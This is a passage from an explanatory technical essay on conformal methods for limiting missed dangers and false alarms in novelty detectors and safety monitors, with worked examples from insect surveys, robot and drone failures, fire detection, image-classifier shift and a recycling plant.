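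Better scores for insects now exist. *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses images of additional species to learn the boundary between each known species and similar unknown ones. It reports a mean AUROC of 98.4% on part of the Open-Insect benchmark. According to *TerraIncognita* (2025), that benchmark includes a test set of species that are probably undescribed. A high AUROC does not determine the threshold, but the subtraction method could set one for such a score, probably with far fewer false alarms than in 2018.

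### Knowing how common novel insects are

Scientists will rarely know the exact share of novel insects. Liu and colleagues prove that an upper limit on the share is enough for the guarantee to hold, if novel insects tend to score higher than known ones. But a cautiously high limit can cause many known insects to be flagged as novel.

Suppose the true share of novel insects is 10% and the scientists use 11%. One in eleven of the insects the algorithm counts as novel is then really a known one. To keep the estimated miss rate at 5%, the detector can leave at most 55% of these known insects unflagged, since 55% of one-eleventh is 5%. Because they have the same range of scores as other known insects, the detector must flag at least 45% of all known insects, even with unlimited data and a score that separates the two groups perfectly. If the scientists use 20%, it must flag at least 90%.

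The experiments showed the same sensitivity. In the 2018 paper, overstating the share by at most one percentage point raised the false-alarm rate by up to 34 percentage points but raised the detection rate by no more than 5.

Understating the share is worse for safety. If the true share is 10% and the scientists use 5%, a detector with a perfect score and a 5% target would miss more than half of the novel insects.

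The two samples cannot provide the upper limit on the novel share that the guarantee needs. Suppose 10% of the insects are novel, but two-fifths of these belong to species that look exactly like known ones in photographs. Only 6% of the mixed sample would then appear novel. *DEDPUL* (2019), which deals with the same kind of mixture, explains that the data determine only the largest possible share of known items, and therefore only a lower limit on the novel share.

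Even the smallest share that fits the data is hard to limit from above. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010), which Liu and colleagues cite, proves that no distribution-free method can give a useful upper confidence limit on this share for a broad class of distributions of normal inputs. An exception is when normal inputs can take only finitely many values.

The share can be estimated under further assumptions. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) gives conditions on a classifier under which the data do determine the share, and proves how quickly its estimate converges. The 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues compares nine estimators and finds that several work well with enough data. But an estimate can be too low, in which case the limit on misses no longer follows. The 2022 paper recommends computing three estimates and, if they differ, using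 one called C-ROC, although C-ROC tended to underestimate the share in the paper's simulations. This may be a sensible way to avoid false alarms but is a poor choice for a safety case.

Liu and colleagues also suggest inspecting some of the data. If an expert identified 1,000 randomly chosen insects and found 100 novel ones, the 95% upper limit on the share of novel insects would be about 11.7%. With that limit and a 5% target, the detector would have to flag about two-thirds of known insects if the true share were 10%. The scientists would do better to set the threshold directly from the novel specimens the expert had labelled. If the detector flagged every insect that scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring of 29 such specimens, it would be guaranteed to detect at least 90% of novel insects, with 95% confidence.

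The subtraction method is therefore most useful when labelling is impractical and scientists have good independent evidence of the share, for example from earlier surveys.

### When novel insects get low scores

The proof of an upper limit on the share also assumes that, at every threshold, the detector flags at least as large a fraction of the mixed population as of the clean one. A detector can fail this condition, as happened with generative models that scored pictures of house numbers as less unusual than the photographs they had been trained on.

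This is the least worrying of the assumptions. Scientists can check it, at least approximately, by comparing the scores in the two samples. If it fails, the damage to the detection rate is limited. Suppose again that the true share is 10%, the scientists use 11%, and the target miss rate is 5%. At worst, all the unflagged insects that the algorithm counts as novel really are novel. They make up 0.55% of the population (5% of 11%), which is 5.5% of the novel insects. Sampling error adds to that, as before. But the false-alarm rate would be very high, because the detector would have to flag insects with low scores.

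### When known insects look different in the field

The subtraction also relies on known insects having the same score distribution in both samples. That is doubtful if the clean sample consists of sharp photographs of museum specimens and the mixed sample comes from a field camera. *Insect Identification in the Wild* (2024) lists "significant distribution shifts" among the main difficulties of automated insect monitoring.

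A small difference can ruin the estimate. In the earlier example, 60% of clean insects scored x or lower. Suppose blur raises the scores of field photographs, so that only 55% of the known insects in the mixed sample score x or lower. These make up 495 of the 545 mixed insects at or below x, so the other 50 are novel. Since the sample contains 100 novel insects, the true miss rate is 50%, but the algorithm still calculates 5%.

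*Novel Node Category Detection Under Subpopulation Shift* (2024) addresses a version of this problem for items in a network, where known groups become more or less common between the two samples. Its method trains a classifier to flag enough of the mixed items while flagging few of the clean ones. "Recall" usually means the detection rate, but the paper uses it for the share of all mixed items that the classifier flags, whether novel or not. The paper states this clearly and explains that no labels are available to count only the novel ones. A limit on this kind of recall therefore does not limit how many novel items the classifier misses.

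A few novel insects in the clean sample would do less harm. As long as novel insects tend to score higher, this contamination makes the estimated miss rate too high, so the algorithm lowers the threshold and flags more insects. In an ordinary conformal detector, contamination tends to raise the threshold and cause more misses. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) studies that case, and its guarantees cover false alarms.

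### A species that arrives later

Finally, the theorem assumes that future novel insects come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample. Novel insects may become more or less common overall, but the mix of species among them must stay the same.

Suppose an invasive species reaches the stream a year after the scientists set their threshold, and its photographs look just like those of a known species. The detector in the example flags 40% of known insects. If the invader's scores are distributed like theirs, the detector also flags about 40% of invaders and misses the other 60%. The original calculation was correct, because the detector still catches 95% of the novel species that were in the mixed sample. That sample contained no invaders, and a larger one taken at the same time would not have contained any either.

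The detection rate can fall even if no new species arrives. A detector that misses every member of one species but catches all other novel insects has a 95% detection rate when that species makes up 5% of novel insects. If the species grows to half of all novel insects, the rate drops to 50%.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge this assumption in both versions of their paper. They explain that the guarantee makes no sense without a well-defined distribution of novel inputs and is therefore unsuitable when an adversary chooses the inputs. The later work on estimating shares and on changes in known groups does not remove this requirement.

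For a safety engineer, this means the danger must already be reasonably common in the mixed data. If one camera image in 10,000 shows a danger, the theorem requires about 350 billion independent images in each sample for a 5% error allowance and 95% confidence. The simulations suggest far fewer might be enough, but even a thousandth of that number is 350 million. If a danger has never occurred, its share of the mixed data is zero, so no sample is large enough.

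## Warning systems calibrated on recorded failures

Limiting misses is much simpler when there are labelled records of past cases of the danger. The rank argument works for any kind of example, so a designer can apply it to recorded dangers instead of normal inputs and thereby limit the miss rate. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, which calibrates its monitor only on successful runs, acknowledges that a guarantee of catching failures requires either failure data or assumptions about how failures are distributed.

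Suppose a designer has n recorded dangers and a score that tends to rise with danger. For a target miss rate α, the designer rounds α(n + 1) down to a whole number k and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest of the n scores. The alarm sounds for every input that scores at or above the threshold. By the rank argument, a new danger that is exchangeable with the recorded ones scores below the threshold with probability at most k/(n + 1), which is at most α. With 39 recorded dangers and a 5% target, the threshold is the second-lowest score.

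This calculation uses no normal examples and, unlike the insect survey method, doesn't require the designer to know how common dangers are. But it puts no limit on false alarms.

### What a poor score costs

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, used this method to warn of failed grasps by a robot arm. A neural network estimated the probability that the robot would pick up and carry an object, and a low estimate set off the warning. The objects and grasps came from a synthetic data set. With a 5% target, the system missed 5% of failures and raised false alarms for 11% of successful grasps, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. With a 10% target, it missed 10% and raised false alarms for 4%.

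The researchers then replaced the network's estimate with a random number. The miss rate stayed within its limit, but the false-alarm rate rose to 90–95%. As in the insect survey, a random score can catch 95% of failures only by flagging about 95% of all cases. When they mixed the estimate with noise instead, false alarms increased with the amount of noise.

By contrast, a detector that flags driving frames at random keeps its false-alarm limit but misses nearly every danger. An operator would notice a useless warning system within minutes because the alarm would hardly ever stop, but a novelty detector with an equally useless score rarely raises an alarm, so the fault may go unnoticed until the detector misses something.

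Good scores are sometimes available. Luo and colleagues used recorded traffic from Boston and Singapore to predict the paths of other road users, and based the score on how close they would come. With 50 to 70 unsafe examples, the miss rate stayed within the limit and the false-alarm rate was well below 1%. The unsafe examples were cases where another road user came within a set distance, not crashes.

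### The smallest miss rate on offer

With n recorded dangers, if the miss rate limit α is less than 1/(n + 1), even the lowest recorded score is too high a threshold to guarantee that limit, and the alarm has to sound for everything. A useful system therefore needs at least 19 recorded dangers to guarantee a 5% limit, and at least 99 to guarantee a 1% limit.

Luo and colleagues prove that a warning system relying only on the ranking of scores cannot guarantee an average miss rate below 1/26 from 25 recorded dangers without raising more false alarms. A designer who wants a 1% limit could use the lowest recorded score as the threshold 26% of the time and sound the alarm whatever the score the other 74% of the time. The average miss rate would be 26% of 1/26, or 1%, but the false-alarm rate would be at least 74%.

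Recorded failures are often scarce. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent et al., 2025) proposes that a person watch simulated flights of a small drone and stop any that look unsafe. A monitor then compares the drone's current state with the states in which earlier flights became unsafe and with states from safe flights, and sounds an alarm when the current state is close enough to the unsafe ones. One set of experiments used 25 unsafe flights, in which the drone hit a pillar, so the smallest miss rate the method could guarantee was 1/26, or 3.8%.

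They calculated the threshold from the distances between the unsafe states, so they did not have to hold any flights back. A random forest, a standard type of classifier, separated safe from unsafe flights about as well, but they had to reserve 10 of the 25 unsafe flights to calibrate it, which raised its smallest possible limit to 1/11, or 9.1%. The drawback of reusing the data, as Duchi pointed out, is that such methods cannot guarantee a rate for the particular sample in hand without stronger assumptions.

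The drone guarantee also counts an alarm as a success if it sounds at the moment the flight becomes unsafe, which may be too late. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) instead calibrated on data from a quarter of a second before each failure, though this still leaves a pilot very little time to react. They simulated a manoeuvre in which a test pilot applies the rudder for one second in each direction, and counted a run as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. A simple model predicted the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead, and the monitor compared that prediction with those from 50 unsafe runs and many safe ones. Over ten such data sets, each tested on 500 new runs, the average miss rate stayed below the target.

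Each simulated run used an aircraft with randomly chosen handling characteristics, so a 5% limit on missed failures is an average over possible aircraft. In the simulation, a given aircraft responds to the manoeuvre the same way every time, so the monitor catches that aircraft's failure on every flight or on none. A pilot therefore cannot read the 5% as the chance of a miss on the next flight.

### Fire and smoke

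With more recorded dangers, a designer can set stricter limits. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) tested two small image detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, on 4,306 photographs. Each detector draws boxes around suspected fire or smoke and gives each box a confidence between 0 and 1. The simplest score for an image is its highest box confidence. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, YOLOv8n missed 17.3% of images with fire or smoke and YOLOv5s missed 8.4%.

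Sandireddy then set the threshold using the fire and smoke images in a random half of the photographs, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 200 times. The averages were:

| Target miss rate | YOLOv8n misses | YOLOv8n false alarms | YOLOv5s misses | YOLOv5s false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8% | 1.3% | 9.9% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 9.2% | 0.9% | 6.9% |

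False alarms rise steeply at the 1% target because the detector gives some fires very low scores. For a few images, such as one of a tiny fire on the horizon, YOLOv8n drew no box, so the score was zero. If more than 1% of fire and smoke images scored zero, only a threshold of zero could meet a 1% target, and every image would set off the alarm.

The limit also applies only to the average across kinds of danger. At the 5% target, the detectors missed less than 1% of images showing both fire and smoke, but more than 8% of images showing only smoke. Smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so an early-warning system would do worst on the images most important for early warning. Sandireddy states this and suggests a separate threshold for each category.

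### Limiting both kinds of error

A designer with labelled examples of both normal and dangerous inputs can limit both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. *PAC-Wrap* (Li, Ji et al., 2022) calculates two thresholds for the same anomaly score. It uses normal examples to set the threshold above which the detector can flag an input without exceeding the false-alarm limit, and anomalies to set the threshold below which the detector can pass an input without exceeding the miss limit.

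If the score separates the two groups well, a single threshold can meet both limits. If the groups overlap too much, some scores are too low to flag and too high to pass, and PAC-Wrap gives no verdict on those inputs. In a test that treated handwritten 8s as anomalies among 0s, 6s and 9s, with both limits at 5%, it left an average of 34.5% of images undecided.

The system needs a safe response to those undecided inputs. An anomaly does not count as a miss if the detector abstains, so a detector that always abstained would satisfy both limits. The miss limit would be of little use in a car that kept driving as normal whenever its detector was undecided.

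When abstaining is not an option, the method loosens both limits in steps until one threshold can meet them. The limits had to rise from 5% to 15% to find bald people in photographs of celebrities, and from 5% to 25% to find high earners in census data. On spacecraft sensor data, they rose from 10% to 40% or 50%. The guarantee remained valid, but an engineer could hardly rely on a monitor that might miss 40% of faults.

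*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a way to monitor neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. When the designer chooses the warning threshold, the method searches for one that, with 90% confidence, keeps false alarms below a set limit and catches at least a chosen share of failures before they happen. If no threshold meets both targets, the method returns none. Depending on the targets, this happened in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, even with permitted false-alarm rates of 15% to 50%. In the other runs, both limits held on new attempts at familiar tasks. The four other failure detectors in the comparison guarantee only a false-alarm limit.

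A refusal of this kind is useful evidence for a safety case because the engineer learns from it before deployment that the score is not good enough.

### Ninety-nine recorded failures

The gap between an average and a single calibration set returns when the guarantee limits misses. With 99 recorded failures and a 1% target, the threshold is the lowest of the 99 scores, and the average miss rate is exactly 1% if scores cannot tie. But a company has only one set of 99. Its true miss rate exceeds 2% if all 99 failures happen to come from the 98% with the highest scores:

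0.98⁹⁹ ≈ 13.5%

By the same calculation, the miss rate exceeds 1% for about 37% of calibration sets and exceeds 3% for about 5% of them. The company can therefore be 95% confident only that its miss rate is below about 3%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, it needs 299 failures, as in the binomial tests of controllers.

Luo and colleagues correctly describe the guarantee as marginal, but they invite the stronger reading that it holds for each calibration set. They ask whether 30 dangerous examples can give a provable 5% miss rate, and answer yes. With 30 examples, the miss rate averages about 3.2% across calibration sets, but about 21% of those sets give a rate above 5%. Luo and colleagues also write that the conformal guarantee "always holds", whereas a calibration-conditional one holds only with a stated probability. That comparison is misleading because unlucky calibration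 sets occur in both cases, and the marginal guarantee includes them in its average.

On a second driving data set, with about 50 unsafe examples for calibration, the paper reports that the miss rate had a variance of 0.0019 at a 4% target, and it calls such variances very low. But the corresponding standard deviation is about 4.4 percentage points, which is larger than the target. Some of that spread comes from the limited number of unsafe examples in each test set.

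They also make the stronger guarantee seem to need more data than it does. The general inequality they use requires about 600 dangerous examples for 95% confidence in a 5% limit, but 59 are enough if the designer sets the threshold at the lowest recorded score. *PAC-Wrap* gives the same minimum.

In the handwriting test, *PAC-Wrap* compares its method with a marginal one on 300 resampled calibration sets. The marginal method missed 5.1% of anomalies on average, close to its 5% target, but its miss rate exceeded 5% on roughly 55% of the sets, compared with fewer than 2% for PAC-Wrap. The paper understates the marginal guarantee when it says that it holds for "only one test data point". The guarantee applies to each future input that meets the exchangeability condition, so it also limits the expected share of misses over many such inputs.

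*When accuracy hides risk* (2026) studies software that confirms from video that a surgeon has a sufficiently clear view of the anatomy. The dangerous error is a false confirmation. Calibration by group limited these errors on average, but 19% to 32% of resampled calibrations exceeded the limit for at least one group. A stricter rule added assurance for the particular system, but with one of the scores tested, it confirmed only 6 of 62 adequate views in time, compared with 11 under the ordinary rule.

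### Which failures get recorded

With more recordings, results vary less between calibration sets, but the limit still applies only to dangers like the recorded ones. Simulated failures represent only what the simulation includes. In one experiment, the drone researchers changed how often flights started on each side of a room, which changed the pillars the drone tended to hit. When a quarter of the calibration flights started on one side, the miss rate stayed near its 5% target however often test flights started there. When no calibration flights started on that side, the miss rate rose sharply as collisions there became more common.

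Total variation distance can be used to limit the effect of such changes on the average miss rate. If a quarter of recorded failures are of one type and that share grows to a half, with each type otherwise unchanged, the distance is at most 0.25, so a 5% limit on the average miss rate rises to 30%. The monitor's measured miss rate was far lower, but the guarantee did not ensure that. If the new failures are all of a type missing from the recordings, the distance can be 1, and the limit then rules out no miss rate at all.

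Podolinsky and colleagues found a similar weakness when robots attempted unfamiliar tasks. The promised early detection rate held in only 57% to 90% of the certified runs, depending on the target.

Staged failures can differ from real ones even when they look alike. Developers of fall alarms for elderly people often test them on volunteers who fall onto padding. *Energy-Efficient Fall-Detection System Using LoRa and Hybrid Algorithms* explains that people in a real fall try to protect themselves, while volunteers, who are usually young and healthy, follow instructions. *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012) tested published algorithms on recordings of real falls. The review *Challenges, issues and trends in fall detection systems* reports that the 13 algorithms detected an average of 57% of these falls, although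 such algorithms had succeeded on simulated ones.

Later results are better. *A Feature Engineering Method for Smartphone-Based Fall Detection* lists three detectors that learned from staged falls and caught between 87% and 93% of the real falls in one data set. The one that caught 93% also raised false alarms for about 27% of ordinary activities. But *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, a recent review, found consistently higher performance in simulated conditions than in real dementia care. A conformal threshold set on staged falls would guarantee a miss rate only for staged falls, so the miss rate for real falls would have to be measured on real falls.

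Real incident records have gaps of their own, because someone has to notice a failure and report it. Suppose a factory's old alarm catches 80% of machine faults, and only those faults enter the log. An engineer sets a new threshold on the same score to miss 5% of the logged faults. Every logged fault scored above the old threshold, so the new threshold is at least as high, and the system still misses all the unlogged faults. Its true miss rate is 24%:

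0.80 × 5% + 20% = 24%

The calculation on the log is correct, and more years of the same log would not reveal the problem.

Acting on warnings can also change which failures occur. In the drone simulation, the original controller crashed in 52% of flights. When Feldman and colleagues made the controller avoid the region that the monitor classified as unsafe, it crashed in 32% of 50 test flights, often at the corners of obstacles. The monitor could not warn of these new crashes because they happened outside the region it had learned from the old ones. Crashes fell to 14% with a different design, which left the original controller in charge until a warning and then steered towards the path of an earlier safe flight.

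## Image classifiers used in conditions unlike their calibration data

Conditions also change for ordinary reasons, such as a dusty lens, the arrival of winter, or a shop replacing its product photographs with drawings. The new images are then no longer exchangeable with the calibration images, so the rank argument no longer limits the error rate, and someone has to measure it under the new conditions.

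### Photographs and sketches

Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested prediction sets from three families of vision-language models, CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with a short text description of each possible label. They set a threshold for 90% coverage using half of 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. Then they applied that threshold to ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 drawings for each of the same categories.

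Overall coverage on the drawings was only slightly reduced, at about 86% for all three models, but for the worst category the shortlist never contained the right label. Between 10% and 12% of categories had coverage below 70%. If a category's true coverage were 90%, a sample of 50 drawings would almost never give a result below 70%.

The average stayed high because easy drawings made up for hard ones. The shortlist contained the true label 97% to 99% of the time when a model's first choice was right, but 65% to 75% of the time when the first choice was wrong. Categories the models often misidentified therefore had low coverage. An engineer with only the photographs could not have found these categories using any of the measures the researchers tried. Coverage on drawings had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with accuracy on drawings, but at most 0.19 with accuracy, confidence or coverage on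 photographs.

Coverage for the worst category was already about 20% on ordinary photographs, so the change of style was not the only cause of the low coverage. In a separate test on 196 types of car, with no shift, CLIP reached its 90% average but covered the worst type only 18% of the time. The marginal theorem allows this, and Sharma and Dutta correctly treat marginal coverage as only an average. By "safety" they mean coverage, as they did not measure harm.

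They also tried several repairs. These are the results for CLIP on the drawings:

| How the thresholds were set | Average coverage | Worst category | Average shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, from photographs | 86% | 0% | 27 labels |
| One per category, from photographs | 87% | 0% | 45 labels |
| One per group of similar categories, from photographs | 83% | 0% | 30 labels |
| One threshold, after using unlabelled drawings to realign the scores | 90% | 0% | 28 labels |
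| One per category, from labelled drawings | 91% | 75% | 39 labels |

Only labelled drawings helped the worst category much, raising its coverage to 75%. That is below target, but the lowest of 1,000 measured rates would be about that low by chance even if every category's true coverage were 90%. Larger models were more accurate but still left 10% to 13% of categories below 70% coverage. Raising the target to 99.9% brought coverage for CLIP's worst category up to only 31%, with an average shortlist of 453 labels.

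### Unfamiliar style and unfamiliar content

A category with zero coverage corresponds to a harmless kind of input that always sets off a novelty alarm, like the rare tissue type in the hospital example. The figures do not carry over to novelty alarms, because prediction sets are calibrated on the true label's score, which a novelty detector doesn't use. The categories a model misidentifies may not be the ones with high anomaly scores.

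A novelty detector that flags a sketch of a familiar animal is correct, because the sketch comes from a different distribution than the calibration photographs, but the alarm is useless. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, measured how often detectors confuse new styles with new objects. They collected 31,807 photographs of 637 kinds of object outside the usual 1,000 categories. They took all of them from ImageNet's parent collection so that the style would match, and compared them with drawings of familiar objects.

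All nine detectors tended to give the drawings of familiar objects higher anomaly scores than they gave new objects. Averaged over 13 networks, the probability that a new object scored higher than a drawing was between 26% and 46%, depending on the detector. Zooming in on a photograph could also raise its anomaly score. Three detectors rated a picture of an ostrich as more normal than 99% of the new objects. After the researchers zoomed in, that figure fell to about 61% for two of the three, although the classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence.

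*OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), counts a blurry picture of a dog as normal because the classifier should still recognise the dog. They report that all current methods have trouble with such images included, and *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) attributes the difficulty to detectors' heavy reliance on changes in style. The benchmark's definition of normal is sensible, but the conformal theorem uses a different one. If the calibration set contains only sharp photographs, the theorem does not limit how often blurry dogs trigger alarms, even though they are normal by the benchmark's definition.

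The size of a shift does not indicate whether it is dangerous, because the total variation limit on alarms is the same for harmless and dangerous shifts of equal size.

### Raising the threshold after a harmless change

Suppose a recycling plant photographs 10,000 items a day, including ten gas canisters that could explode in the shredder. The anomaly scores of ordinary items follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Canister scores have the same spread but a mean of 3. A threshold of 1.645 gives a 5% false-alarm rate.

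Several brands then change their packaging, which raises the scores of ordinary items by 1 but does not change the canisters' scores. The staff can inspect only about 500 items a day, so they raise the threshold until the number of alarms returns to normal.

| | Threshold | Ordinary items flagged per day | Canisters caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1.645 | about 500 | 91% |
| New packaging | 1.645 | about 2,600 | 91% |
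| New packaging, higher threshold | 2.645 | about 500 | 64% |

The plant now misses almost four canisters a day instead of about one. Nobody would notice from the number of alarms, which hasn't changed. If the old packaging came back, the detector would flag only about 40 ordinary items a day and might seem to have improved, but it would still miss over a third of the canisters.

The staff could reach the same threshold, about 2.645, if they followed the conformal method exactly, recalibrating on a large, fresh sample of ordinary items. The 5% guarantee would then hold again. To recover the lost detections, they need a better score, perhaps by retraining the detector so that the new packaging no longer looks unusual.

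### Reweighting for a known shift

Sometimes engineers know how conditions have changed. A camera calibrated mostly by day might now work half the time at night. They can then give each calibration image a weight w, equal to how much more common such images are in the new conditions than in the old. *ConfHit* (2026) gives the resulting p-value, which Jin and Candès developed for detecting outliers. With scores that rise with novelty, it is:

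p = (w of the new image + total w of calibration images that score at least as high) / (total w of all the images, including the new one)

Suppose 90 calibration images were taken by day and 9 at night, in proportion to how common each was. If day and night images are now equally common, each night image should count ten times as much as a day image. Suppose a new night image scores below four of the calibration images, all taken at night. Its ordinary p-value is 5/100, so the alarm sounds at α = 5%. Its weighted p-value is (10 + 40)/(180 + 10), or about 26%, so the image passes.

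Reweighting removes alarms raised only because an image was taken at night, but here it also prevents the detector from ever flagging a night image at α = 5%, however strange the image is. Even a night image that scores higher than everything in the calibration set has a p-value of 10/190, or 5.3%.

A common summary of this drawback is the effective sample size, the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 33, and 33 equally weighted images would allow p-values as low as 3%. *Beyond Validity* (2026) therefore treats effective sample size as a useful diagnostic but not a full description of the effects of weighting.

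The method is valid if the weights are correct and if everything that normally occurs in the new conditions could also have occurred in the old ones, as Hennhöfer and colleagues point out. If the camera had never worked at night, no weighting of daytime images would help. Someone must also decide which new inputs count as normal. If engineers estimate the weights from all the images the camera now records, and dangerous inputs have become more common, the method may treat the increase as normal and raise fewer alarms about it.

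### Slow drift and sudden changes

When nobody knows the exact shift, a limit on its size can still help. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove how much coverage a conformal method can lose. Translated to alarms, their result for independent examples and the ordinary unweighted method is:

probability of flagging the new input ≤ α + 2(d₁ + … + dₙ)/(n + 1)

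Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the i-th calibration example and that of the new input. If all the calibration examples come from one distribution, the simpler limit of α + d is tighter. Unlike that limit, this result allows every example to come from a different distribution, as happens under gradual drift.

Barber and colleagues also let engineers give older examples less weight, for instance by multiplying it by 0.99 for each step back in time. If the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 per step, the alarm rate can then exceed its set level by at most 2 percentage points. That is minor for a detector set to 10%, but it could triple the alarm rate of one set to 1%. After a sudden change, the guarantee recovers only gradually. The excess could be up to 37 percentage points after 100 new examples and about 5 after 300.

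With these weights, the whole past counts for no more than 99 recent examples, so the p-value can never fall below 1%.

In a test on two and a half years of Australian electricity data, with a target of 90%, the ordinary method covered 85.2% of outcomes and the weighted method covered 89.0%. After the data was shuffled to make it exchangeable, the ordinary method covered 89.9%.

An engineer cannot calculate the limit from the data alone, because the distances are unknown. Barber and colleagues say that the limit is useful only to someone who already has reason to think the changes are small, and that no method can guarantee coverage for data unlike anything seen before. The limit also concerns needless alarms, so it does not help the recycling plant find its canisters.

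### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Another approach makes no assumption about how the data change. Barber and colleagues describe a method by Gibbs and Candès that compares recent coverage with the target and adjusts the level for the next prediction. The driving monitor that widens its safety margin after a bad prediction takes the same general approach.

A novelty detector that aims to flag 5% of ordinary items could lower its working level by 0.00475 whenever it flags an ordinary item and raise it by 0.00025 whenever it passes one. Each reduction is as large as 19 increases, so the adjustments cancel out only if the detector flags one ordinary item in 20. If the share flagged stayed above or below 5%, the level would keep moving until the detector flagged nothing or everything, which would push the share back. The long-run average share therefore approaches 5% whatever happens to the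 data.

But a long-run average allows bad periods. A detector that flagged every item for one hour in 20 and none in the other 19 would also average 5%. The method also needs feedback from someone who establishes which items were ordinary, including those that passed without an alarm. At the recycling plant, it would automatically raise the threshold to around 2.645, as the staff did by hand, and let more than a third of the canisters through.

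### Betting against exchangeability

Engineers can test for a change instead of adapting to it. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds on a test that works like a series of bets. The test starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each new p-value before it arrives. If the data are exchangeable and the method breaks ties at random, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no betting strategy has a positive expected profit. In that case, the probability that the money ever reaches c times the starting amount is at most 1/c. An alarm set at 100 units therefore has at most a 1% chance of sounding falsely, however long the test runs.

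One possible bet multiplies the money by 1.5 − p, which averages 1 if nothing has changed. At the recycling plant, the new packaging makes small p-values more common. If the calibration set is large, a test that always made this bet would typically reach 100, and so detect this harmless change, after a couple of dozen items.

Prinster and colleagues saw the same thing with predictions of medical spending. When they changed the mix of people after the 500th of 3,000 cases, coverage rose above its 90% target, yet the standard test raised an alarm. Their own test, which estimates how the mix of inputs has changed and reweights the calibration data, raised no alarm. On small photographs with added brightness, their test raised no alarm for a mild change that set off the standard test, but it did raise one when the corruption was severe.

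It also reacted quickly when the relation between inputs and outcomes changed. With the chance of a false alarm set at 1%, its delay averaged 116 to 190 cases on three data sets, compared with 537 to 803 for an earlier method that tracks prediction errors directly.

*WATCH* can separate harmful changes from harmless ones because its main test compares each prediction with the true outcome, while a second test checks only the inputs. If only the second test detects a change, the change is probably harmless. A novelty detector without labels can run only the second kind of test, so it cannot separate the two in this way.

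Earlier versions of the paper left out a condition that the theorem needs, roughly that a new example may depend on which examples came before but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues found the gap after using an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to review the theory. They added the condition and a counterexample to the old theorem, and report that the experiments are unaffected.

A test that raises no alarm does not prove that conditions are unchanged. The 1% limits only false alarms, and the test can easily miss a change. Each canister multiplies the money by at most 1.5, and only ten arrive at the plant each day among thousands of ordinary items. When nothing else has changed, those ordinary items typically reduce the money by about 4% each, so a test that always made this bet would almost certainly never detect the canisters. A more cautious strategy would lose less, but Prinster and colleagues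 leave to future work how quickly it would detect particular kinds of change. No strategy can detect a change that leaves the p-values unchanged.

The absence of an alarm is evidence against changes that the test is known to catch. If the test had detected a certain fault within 200 examples in nearly every trial, 1,000 examples without an alarm would be good reason to think that fault was absent.

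People can also read too much into an alarm from the exchangeability test, because coverage may have fallen only a little. Barber and colleagues describe data in which the chance of a "yes" alternates between, for example, 51% and 49%. A long enough series is clearly not exchangeable, but a conformal method with a 90% target still has coverage of at least 86%.

### When only new labels will do

None of the failed repairs on sketches used labelled drawings. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove that failure is sometimes unavoidable without labelled data from the new conditions.

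In a simplified version of the argument, a classifier trained on clear photographs of animals now receives many murky ones. In one possible world, every murky picture shows a dog. In another, every murky picture shows a fox, and half of all foxes appear in murky pictures. The old labelled photographs are the same in both worlds, and so are the new unlabelled pictures, however many are collected. To cover 90% of foxes in the second world, a method must list "fox" for at least 80% of the murky pictures. Because it has the same data in both worlds, it must do the same in the first, where every one of those entries is wrong.

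The theorem concerns useful shortlists, because a method can always avoid the problem by listing every label. It also allows any kind of shift. If engineers know that each class still looks the same and only the class frequencies have changed, separate thresholds set for each class on the old data remain valid. Han and colleagues found that such thresholds sometimes helped even without that assurance, though engineers could not have told from the thresholds beforehand whether they would. On corrupted photographs, the thresholds raised the worst class's coverage from 39% to 67%. When the researchers moved an action-recognition system to data from different sensors, average coverage was about 50% and the worst class's coverage stayed near zero.

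They also calculate how many new labels are enough. For K classes and a tolerance ε in each threshold, the number per class grows in proportion to (log K)/ε², so halving the tolerance requires four times as many labels. For 95% confidence that all 1,000 ImageNet categories have at least 90% coverage, their method needs 101 labelled drawings per category before it can exclude any label from a shortlist. ImageNet-Sketch has about half that many per category. Rare classes require still more labelling if the examples come from the ordinary stream of inputs.

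The recycling plant has a similar problem. Suppose dust on the lens caused the extra alarms by raising every score by 1, including those of the canisters. With the threshold at 2.645, the detector would still catch 91% of canisters, compared with 64% after the packaging change. Canisters are so rare that the unlabelled scores would look almost the same in both cases. The staff could identify the cause by sending 50 empty canisters down the belt. The detector would flag about 46 of them if the cause was dust and about 32 if it was packaging.

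## Jailbreak detection when attackers adapt

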